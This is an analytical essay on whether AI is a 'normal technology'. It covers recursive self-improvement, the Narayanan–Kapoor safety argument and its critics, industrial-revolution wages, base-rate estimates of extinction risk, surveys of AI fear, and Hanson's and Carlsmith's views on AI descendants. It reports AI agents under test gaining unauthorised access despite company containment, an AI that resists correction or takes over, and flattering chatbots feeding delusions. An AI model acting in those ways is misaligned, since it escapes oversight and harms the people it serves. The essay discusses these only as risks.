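Steam engines helped make more steam engines. They pumped water out of the coal mines and drove the tools that shaped the cylinders, but the ideas for better engines came from people.

AI contributes to the design work too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. If AI did most of the work of improving AI, each generation of models might build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this process to begin within 2 to 10 years.

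If one generation of AI models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the development time of the next by a fifth, the successive times are 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on. The total would never exceed 60 months, however many generations there are, and twenty generations would arrive in just under five years.

But if 6 of the original 12 months are spent on work that clever software cannot speed up, such as building data centres or waiting for experimental results, only the other 6 months shrink, and the same twenty generations take about twelve and a half years. Progress is still rapid, but there is no explosion. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the work cannot be sped up, and whether each improvement is as easy to find as the last.

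Direct evidence from 2026 is thin and mixed. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, reports two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents research questions from papers that had not yet come out. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the finding may not last, as the "yet" in the title suggests.

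Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also distinguishes engineering from research in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to outdo any human within a few years at the engineering that AI training requires. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, goes much further. He told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the "singularity", a point at which technology changes too fast for humans to predict, was in its early stages, citing AI's work at the frontier of science. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his motives are among those in dispute.

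### Undoing mistakes

People learned slowly from boiler explosions, and many died in the meantime. The steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi in 1865 and killed more than 1,100 people. Forty years later, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. Massachusetts then wrote rules for boilers, and other states followed.

Nuclear technology allows less room for error. About 2,600 square kilometres around Chernobyl remain closed to ordinary settlement forty years after the accident. A large nuclear war might leave no government able to apply its lessons.

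Whether a dangerous AI model can be withdrawn depends on who has it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Grok's owner did. A company can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because copies are already on other people's machines. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones.

The worst case would be a system that people wanted to correct but could not, because it had gained the means to stop them. Boilers offer no precedent for this. No one has observed such a system, so the danger is a prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary precautions can prevent it.

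### The normal technology view

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They use the word to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

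In AI as Normal Technology, "normal" does not mean harmless or dull. According to a September 2025 guide to the paper, powerful technologies regularly have social effects that nobody predicts; for example, hardly anyone foresaw that flattering chatbots might feed users' delusions, while the widely forecast use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised at the time.

They predict that AI will change the economy over decades. They see four stages between a new ability and its effects, each with its own speed limit. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take the longest. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

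Caution slows adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, for example whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

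Their safety argument starts from the claim that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so governments, companies and users have many chances to step in. They also think people can control AI without first achieving alignment, which means making AI systems' goals match what their makers intend. In the guide, they wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

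The idea is that the limits should lie outside the machine. If a bank requires a second employee to approve every large payment, a program that prepares payments cannot remove that requirement by becoming more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor give little space to recursive self-improvement for the same reason, since an AI that improves its own design does not change the bank's rules by doing so.

They acknowledge that misuse needs a separate argument, because a criminal does not have to wait for an organisation to adapt. That argument relies on what they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, and they give cybersecurity as a precedent. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders used them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing. In the early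 years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites, but governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

The alternative would be to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would work worse for AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and a rival state can match the leaders within months. To stop the spread, a government would therefore have to license models, ban open-weight ones and perhaps restrict where researchers may travel. The US government tried similar controls in the 1990s, when it restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

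They prefer measures that protect against attacks from any source, such as paying people who report software flaws or checking synthetic DNA orders before laboratories fill them. They admit that the United States government has done little of this. Their argument therefore shows that ordinary institutions could control the risks but leaves open whether they will.

### Replies to it

The AI Futures Project disputes the claim of slow adoption by pointing to less cautious adopters. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool goes through committees, contracts and training sessions, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without any of these, possibly against the hospital's policy. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of them are AI companies, politicians and armies. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth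 $800 million with four AI companies, a step that the group's own scenario had placed in late 2026.

It also doubts that the limits on speed are fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If AI systems came to learn as much from each hour on the road as a teenager does, they would need only a small fraction of those two decades. This is a fair reply about learning, but it does less to answer the point about permission, because a court or a licensing office can take years to decide on a system that learned its job in a week.

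The two sides also disagree about what a more intelligent machine could do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They say people have gained power mainly through tools, and that AI is another tool. The AI Futures Project grants that nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein, but replies that Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that anyone who ignored this could not predict much about either. If the gap between AI and people were that large, the difficulty of measuring it would not matter. The comparison shows that such a gap is conceivable but gives no reason to expect one.

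The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts their view of the economy but rejects their view of the risks. He argues that AI models develop abilities their makers did not expect, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His position is consistent because the two halves of the normal technology view rest on different arguments, and slow adoption of AI in offices does not mean that attackers will also be slow to use it.

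*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the view of AI as normal technology has succeeded "primarily because people would like it to be true". This explains reassurance by people's interests, and it has the same limits as explaining alarm that way.

### Which claims the evidence of 2026 bears on

The claim about the economy has held up so far. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. But these figures also fit the view of the AI Futures Project, which expects most of the change to come after a burst of self-improvement inside AI companies.

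Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because they expect slow effects even from fast progress. This is consistent, but it means that little could count against their view for some years.

In a July keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The failed research projects of that summer suggest that no such discontinuity had occurred, at least for research that calls for judgement.

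Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and they want society to concentrate its efforts on deployment. The unauthorised access by agents under test complicates this claim, because an agent can affect outsiders before it is released to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat a test as a kind of deployment, with its own permissions and inspections. That would be sensible, but it would weaken their argument that people need not worry so much about the pace of development.

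The guide's other claim is that control is not particularly hard. The companies involved employ some of the world's leading specialists and had strong reasons to contain their agents, but they failed. This suggests that control is harder than the guide claims, or that companies in a race do not make the necessary effort. It does not show that control is impossible, just as burst boilers did not show that a safe boiler could not be built.

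### What the industrial revolution did to workers

A technology can be normal and still do great harm. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue this in *Power and Progress* (2023), which Narayanan and Kapoor cite on the inequality that earlier technologies brought. According to the book, the early British textile factories made a few people rich, but workers' hours grew longer and their incomes did not rise for almost a hundred years. Wages rose later because new technologies, such as railways, created new kinds of work, and because workers gained the vote and the right to form unions. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that higher productivity does not raise wages by itself.

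The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the claim that wages stagnated while productivity rose. He was answering a newspaper column by James Pethokoukis that repeats the claim, rather than Acemoglu and Johnson themselves. Atkinson cites one study that found large material gains for workers after 1820, even after allowing for health and the environment, and another that found little change in labour's share of income between 1820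 and 1870. He adds that Britain was paying off its debts from the Napoleonic Wars and suffered repeated bad harvests.

He also argues that there was little new wealth to capture. He writes that recent research puts labour productivity growth below 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. At that rate, output per worker would rise by at most 27 percent in sixty years, far less than Allen's figure of 46 percent for a slightly later period.

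If Atkinson is right, factory owners did not simply keep gains that belonged to their workers. But both studies he cites on workers' incomes begin in 1820, about fifty years after the first cotton mills, so they cannot show that wages rose before then. Slow productivity growth would help explain why wages stagnated and is not evidence that they rose. Workers in 1810 would have been no better off if their employers were also doing less well than historians later supposed.

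Atkinson also attacks the motives of those who disagree with him. He writes that they want to slow AI or discredit capitalism, and that the name of Engels alone should make people suspicious, but none of this is evidence of what wages were.

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an online essay, extends the pessimistic argument beyond Britain. Farming brought more food, but also worse health and shorter lives for around ten thousand years. Industry made goods cheap, but for about a century it also caused crowding, pollution and disease. By contrast, vaccines and sanitation helped people almost at once. The essay proposes that technologies that change production, or the power of one group over another, tend to help the powerful first and everyone else later.

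The evidence for this pattern is weak. The essay's list of great transformations came from ChatGPT, and its author admits to asking a leading question about their harms. Commenters object that large cities were already deadly in Roman times and that electricity and the telephone spread with few victims. Still, the main point does not depend on the pattern always holding. If AI followed the course of the industrial revolution exactly, two or three generations might be worse off before their descendants benefited, and calling that normal would be little comfort to them. The author also fears that AI could compress the bad period into a few years and that it could involve biological or nuclear weapons, in which case the gains might never come.

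### Counting past technologies

People who find history reassuring often argue that humanity has survived every technology so far. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a way to turn such a record into a number. If something has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule begins by treating every possible value of the underlying chance, p, as equally likely. It then gives more weight to values that fit the record. If p is the chance that a new technology causes extinction, the chance of n technologies in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p from 0 to 1, with that weighting, is

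∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2)

The estimated chance that the next technology will cause extinction is 1 in 20 if none of 18 past technologies did, and 1 in 200 if none of 198 did.

The two answers differ because past technologies were counted differently, not because anyone learned more about AI. One person counted electricity as a single technology, and another counted the telegraph, the light bulb, the electric motor and the refrigerator separately. The set of past cases used for such an estimate is called the reference class, and here the choice of class changes the estimated risk tenfold. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. With no past cases, the rule gives 1 in 2, a figure that comes entirely from that assumption. Another standard starting assumption, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, gives 1 in 38 and 1 in 398 for the same two records.

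The figures of 1 in 20, quoted as a warning, and 1 in 200, quoted as a comfort, therefore mostly reflect a decision about how to count. The rule also treats all the cases as alike, though a bicycle and a hydrogen bomb pose very different risks of extinction. If one counts only technologies that could plausibly kill most of humanity, say nuclear weapons and engineered germs, n is 2 and the estimate is 1 in 4.

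The record also could not have included an extinction, because nobody would have been left to record it, so s was bound to be zero. Suppose each of the 18 technologies had carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Humanity would still have had about a 15 percent chance of surviving them all, and the surviving historians would have recorded no extinctions in 18 cases, just as they would have if the technologies had been harmless.

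Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence that the risk was low. Some think it is not, because people could not have observed anything else, so the estimate of the risk should stay where it was before anyone consulted history. Others answer that safe worlds contain more people who live to ask the question, so being alive is some evidence of being in a safe one. Near misses avoid much of this difficulty, because people survive to report them. Steam never brought humanity close to extinction, while nuclear weapons came closer to causing a global catastrophe, most famously during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

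AI may also belong in a different class from earlier industrial technologies. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether the right comparison is with technological revolutions or with the emergence of a new and smarter species. Ezra Klein (2026), in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, put much the same choice to Narayanan in an October interview.

The record of new species is much less comforting. Modern humans spread across Europe from about 45,000 years ago, and within several thousand years the Neanderthals had died out. The Denisovans of Asia and the small humans of the Indonesian island of Flores disappeared as well. Under Laplace's rule, three extinctions in three cases would give the next species in that position a 4 in 5 chance of extinction. But this class is no more reliable than the other. Researchers still argue over how far modern humans caused those extinctions,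 and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are endangered but have survived alongside us. Adding them makes three extinctions in six cases, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 2.

AI also differs from a species in ways that could make it safer. People design it, train it and supply its electricity, whereas Neanderthals had no control over how modern humans developed. Whether AI is more like a rival species than a steam engine depends on how far it comes to act without instruction and direct its own development. Narayanan does not think it has gone that far. But he allows an exception to his framework for recursive self-improvement, and the AI Futures Project expects most of the danger to come from that development.

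## Whether fear of AI follows people's own stakes

The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 could not vote, and few people outside their parishes heard from them before they rioted. A lawyer or journalist who expects AI to take over their job can write to a legislator or publish an article. This difference might make AI seem more threatening than factory machines did, even if it were no more dangerous. Nobody polled the English about threshing machines, so the claim that AI alarms more people than those machines did is partly a guess, but recent surveys show who fears AI now.

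### Why professionals might raise the alarm

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, uses horses as his first example. Their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 because cars and tractors had taken over their work. This caused no unrest because horses have no social power. American men without college degrees have only a little. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and Turchin argues that without leaders or organisation they could do little except vote for populists.

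Turchin expects AI to cause more upheaval because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. He worries most about law graduates, noting that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates start on around $190,000 a year, while about half start on around $60,000, many of them with debts of $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work.

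He doesn't say that these people exaggerate the danger. He says they will lose work, and that the danger to everyone else is the revolution or civil war that may follow.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball lists groups whose income AI could threaten, including schools and universities, healthcare, financial services, lawyers, media companies and many other white-collar professions. If one government agency regulated the most advanced AI, he argues, all these groups could lobby it for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful. He cites a Nevada Senate bill as an example of requiring a licensed human to review AI output that competes with the work of licensed professionals. Ball accepts that these groups have every right to argue for their interests, but he wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly.

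Neither writer offers a theory of public fear. To conclude that AI alarms people because it threatens professionals, one also has to show that professionals are unusually afraid and that they pass their fear on. A reader commenting on Transformer's history of technological backlashes addresses the second point, writing that the lawyers, academics, designers and doctors now at risk belong to the class that "shapes policy, regulation, and media narratives". *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker making a blunter version of the argument. This speaker says that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around, and that their talk of extinction expresses anxiety about losing that status.

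### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic explains fear of technology without referring to anyone's job. In the 1970s he, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people how risky they thought 30 activities and technologies were. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts that people also scored each one on nine characteristics, such as whether the risk was new, whether people took it voluntarily, and whether it killed many people at once. The psychologists then used factor analysis, which groups scores that tend to rise and fall together. Two factors, which they called "dread risk" and "unknown risk", accounted for much of the variation.

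A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* also lists unfairness and danger to future generations as part of dread. A hazard scores high on the unknown factor if it is unfamiliar, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. These factors help explain why people fear nuclear accidents more than car accidents, although cars kill far more people. According to *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities*, people feel in control when they drive, see the benefits of driving and don't expect a crash to become a catastrophe.

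An AI takeover would have almost every characteristic on the dread list, but it would also be a disaster, so dreading it isn't necessarily a mistake. It makes sense to fear a hazard that could kill millions at once more than one that kills a single person. Slovic's account, like an explanation based on people's interests, leaves open whether they are right to be afraid.

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI in April 2025 by asking 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and the unknown. Yet the workers rated it, along with browsing the internet, as the least risky, below malware and identity theft. Across all seven hazards, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, but unfamiliarity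 made only a small difference. The questionnaire described generative AI as software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images and video, so the workers were probably not thinking about extinction. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they would rate a system that escaped human control.

Slovic's method works well over a much wider range of hazards. Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination, for *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024). Scores on nine characteristics accounted for 81.8 percent of the variation in average risk ratings. The results clearly reproduced the dread factor but did not fully reproduce the unknown factor.

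If unfamiliarity caused much of the fear of AI, the fear should fade as people get used to the technology. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, although AI became more common in daily life. One year is a short test, and people who use AI more may also see more of its mistakes.

These average ratings can explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but they can't show whether office clerks fear AI more than roofers do. If clerks rated the risk of AI at 80 out of 100 and roofers rated it at 40, equal numbers of each would give an average of 60, the same as if everybody had answered 60. Slovic's account could be right about hazards even if personal stakes explained why some people are more afraid than others.

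### Education and occupation

If people fear AI because it threatens their own interests, those in the most exposed jobs should be the most afraid of it and the most eager to restrict it. If fear depends instead on how dreadful a danger seems, occupation should matter less than which danger people have in mind. Occupation might also seem not to matter if professionals had already spread their fear to everyone through the news. Researchers can't easily rule that out with surveys, but they can test whether professionals are more afraid than other people.

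Graduates are more exposed to AI than other workers. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that 27 percent of American workers with a bachelor's degree were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 12 percent of those with only a high school diploma. If fear of AI depends on exposure, graduates should be more worried than other workers.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents how risky they thought AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves, with five possible answers. The first two columns below show the share who chose one of the two strongest answers about society. The last column shows the share who agreed at least somewhat that they support industry funding for AI research.

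| Education | AI is risky | AI is beneficial | Supports industry funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 48.3% | 20.8% | 39.3% |
| Some college | 49.2% | 26.2% | 51.3% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% | 27.8% | 60.7% |

Graduates saw as much risk in AI as everyone else, but they expected more benefit and were much more willing to have companies fund AI research. If fear for their own careers had turned educated people against AI, one would expect nearly the opposite. Support for industry funding also rose with income, from 46.2 percent of people earning under $35,000 to 68.2 percent of those earning $200,000 or more.

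Education is only a rough guide to someone's job, but Pew's figures by industry show the same pattern. In December 2022, 32 percent of workers in information and technology, one of the industries more exposed to AI, expected AI to help them personally more than it hurt them, while only 11 percent expected the opposite. ChatGPT had been available for only a few weeks, so few of them had used it, and some may have changed their minds since.

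*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, reviews earlier research that found more fear of robots and AI among people with lower incomes and less education. This finding doesn't fit the theory that the alarm begins with the professions, but it could still reflect personal stakes. A warehouse worker with no savings may have more to fear from losing a job than a lawyer does, even if the lawyer is more likely to lose one.

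Age makes more difference than education. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57.4 percent told Eom and colleagues that AI was risky for society, and the share fell with each older group, to 44.1 percent of those over 65. Young people have the longest careers ahead of them, so having more at stake could explain their greater concern. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, because young people are not the age group that knows least about AI.

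People worry about AI more for others than for themselves. Only 24.1 percent of the respondents gave one of the two strongest answers about the risk to them personally, about half the share who did so for society. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports another American study from the same month, in which 55 percent were highly concerned about the effects on society. Only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves than about society.

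These figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that people mainly fear for their own income, because most people think bad things are more likely to happen to others. The Italian workers, for instance, considered themselves less at risk from cyberattacks than people of the same age and expertise, and this tendency was strongest among those in information technology. Someone who privately fears losing their job may also find it more comfortable to say that society is in danger.

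### Different jobs and different countries

Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about their fear of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Respondents said how much each job required eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much AI could ever have them. The further they thought AI fell short of a job's requirements, the more they feared its use in that job.

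Few of these 10,000 people were judges or priests, so those who fear an AI judge are presumably afraid of being judged by one rather than of losing their own jobs. Their stake is that of a defendant or a patient, which gives them a reason to care how good the AI is. A judge who feared being replaced would have a reason to object even to a perfect AI judge.

Fear of AI also varies between regions. Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 47 percent of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25 percent of Southeast Asians and 11 percent of East Asians. Differences in exposure are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since China, Japan and South Korea also employ millions of people in offices. Dong and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as whether a country's stories portray AI as kind or malicious, and what its government has done about it.

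### From exposure to policy

In 2022 the political scientist Aina Gallego and three colleagues published a survey of workers in Spain that tested more directly whether workers at risk want different policies. Most thought new technology was good for their workplace, but those at higher risk of losing their jobs to it were more likely to disagree. Workers who were worried wanted the government to slow technological change, but they were not clearly more likely to want compensation, such as more generous benefits.

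Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda analysed surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. They found that people in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more in favour of redistributing income. This comparison can't show that the risk of automation caused the preference, because people in routine jobs differ from others in many ways.

Experiments avoid that problem by giving some people information and withholding it from others. In three US experiments, Baobao Zhang told workers how automation was affecting jobs or would affect them in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Real layoffs might still change people's politics, because reading about a threat in a survey is much milder than watching a colleague lose a job.

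The Spanish study is the best evidence here that stakes matter, because it links a worker's own risk to a dislike of new technology, and that dislike to a wish to slow the technology down. But all three projects concern automation in general, which had mostly threatened routine work, so such surveys can't show how lawyers will vote if AI takes over much of legal practice.

### The gap between experts and the public

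AI experts are much less worried than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 percent of the public.

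In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Philipp Brauner and his colleagues found a similar gap when they asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers to judge 71 statements about what AI might do. The AI researchers saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. When judging the overall value of AI, the public gave risks about half as much weight as benefits, while the AI researchers gave them only a third as much.

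Self-interest could explain why AI experts think better of AI than the public does, since they earn their living from it, but so could their greater knowledge. Experts can rate a risk lower than the public does even when they have nothing to gain. In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and 30 students to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups put nuclear power first. Fifteen specialists in risk put it twentieth. They included a geographer, an economist and a biologist, and were not a panel of reactor builders. Their rankings mostly followed the number of deaths per year, which was low for nuclear power. No comparable death toll exists for the worst risks of AI, so AI experts can't claim the same advantage over the public.

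AI experts all know the technology well, so comparing those with different employers helps separate the effect of interests from the effect of knowledge. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Their employers may have influenced their answers, although people who already trusted companies may also have been more willing to join one.

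Though optimistic, the experts were about as likely as the public to worry about weak regulation. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. One would expect a wider gap if the experts were simply defending their industry.

Experts also disagree about what to fear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power, with 23.5 percent.

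### Losing a job and losing everything

Most of these surveys ask about "risk" in general, so someone worried about losing their job and someone worried about extinction may give the same answer. People who report high risk may not oppose AI, either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One of their explanations is that some people call AI risky because they think it is powerful and important. People may have thought about early computers similarly. In 1963 Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, surveyed Americans and found that seeing computers as useful tools and seeing them as awesome thinking machines were largely independent, so the same person could hold both views.

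Surveys are more informative when they name the danger. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a research initiative in Zurich, people were more concerned about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Reading dramatic warnings about humanity's future did not make them less concerned about the immediate harms. This is some evidence against Sarah Shoker's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people, at least among the general public, though she may still be right about governments.

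The best comparison between the general public and future professionals on extinction risk uses the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which calls reducing that risk a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the statement word for word. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Half of the students were concerned that AI would harm their job prospects, the kind of personal stake Turchin describes, but this concern did not produce unusual alarm about extinction. One small sample from one university can't represent professionals in general, and the year between the surveys may have affected the results.

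Young adults worry more than older people about AI causing human extinction, as they do about AI in general. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 60 percent of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found no age gap in concern about nuclear weapons, although a nuclear war would take just as many years from the young. This suggests that having more years to lose does not explain their greater fear of extinction from AI.

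YouGov also found that more people said they were concerned about extinction when the question mentioned a possible cause, although extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Similarly, Brauner's German study found little or no connection between how likely people thought a development was and how risky they thought it, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. A poll about extinction may therefore measure how bad the outcome sounds more than how probable people think it is.

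Professionals may have more influence on laws than on public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that Americans broadly favour strong rules on AI but rank the subject low among public issues. When voters don't care much about an issue, organised groups have more say over it. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with support from the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists. Both groups had income to protect, and neither needed to persuade anyone that AI might end humanity. The therapists could also point to chatbots that had given dangerous advice.

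## Humanity compared with the landed aristocracy

Hollywood's screenwriters and the Illinois therapists each defended one profession. If AI came to do every job better and more cheaply than people, all of humanity would be in their position. Several writers have compared humanity in that case to Europe's landed aristocracy at the start of the industrial revolution, some to warn about AI and others to reassure people.

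### Descendants with other values

Robin Hanson's claim that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future rests on three premises: human cultures are plastic, so people can come to hold very different values; cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years; and that pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If he is right, people now alive may have to live alongside more powerful descendants whose values they find alien. He calls such descendants "unaligned", a term from AI research, but none of the three premises is about AI.

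The argument depends mostly on the premise about speed. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and at fifty times that rate it would double in less than six months. It is hard to see what could cause such a jump except artificial minds of some kind. Hanson expects computer emulations of human brains, which people could copy and speed up. He considers these "ems" far more human than other AI, but someone who fears AI might well fear ems too. If the descendants were ordinary humans, their culture might not keep up with the economy, because children would still take about twenty years to grow up.

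Hanson compares this future with the one that alarms people most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He grants three differences. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics rather than flesh, though he doubts that this matters much. It would take over much faster, which he finds implausible. And because it would be one system rather than a whole society, it would be less likely to respect the property of the humans it had made obsolete. A commenter objected that he had left out the death of all humans in the AI scenario, which the commenter considered an important difference. Hanson answers such worries by arguing that people who trust human descendants more than AIs must believe those descendants are far less likely to kill their elders, and should ask themselves how sure they are.

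He also offers an explanation for the timing of the alarm. Most people, he says, are vaguely optimistic about the future but become uneasy when someone describes it in plausible detail. They can usually dismiss the description as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder. This account fits YouGov's finding that more people worry about extinction when the question names a cause. But a detailed description that frightens people can still be accurate.

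Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it with suspicion because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. If your neighbour Bob likes murder and you don't, you have good reason to keep him away from your children. Hanson expects AIs to be unlike Bob, because companies will design them to fill human roles and the law will punish them if they misbehave. Carlsmith counters that an AI can do a person's job well without sharing that person's values, and that the threat of punishment may stop working once AIs hold most of the force.

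Suppose Hanson is right that our descendants' values would drift until we found their world worthless, even after careful thought. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to influence the values of future humans as well, not a reason to relax about AI. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of whatever process produced them, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good argument might have changed his mind, and then he would have been pleased that we abolished it. Hanson can't use this reply, because he denies that reasoning has much to do with how values change.

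Carlsmith admits he is still uncomfortable with the idea of controlling what future people value. Hanson has found an inconsistency in those who fear AI but feel calm about the rest of the future. They could resolve it by worrying less about AI or more about the rest.

### Living off investments

In Hanson's more hopeful version, people retire and live off their investments once their descendants outcompete them. He warns that nothing guarantees this if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. But he argues that property is usually safe even among people who don't care about each other, because thieves fear punishment and groups that might seize others' wealth fear becoming the next victims.

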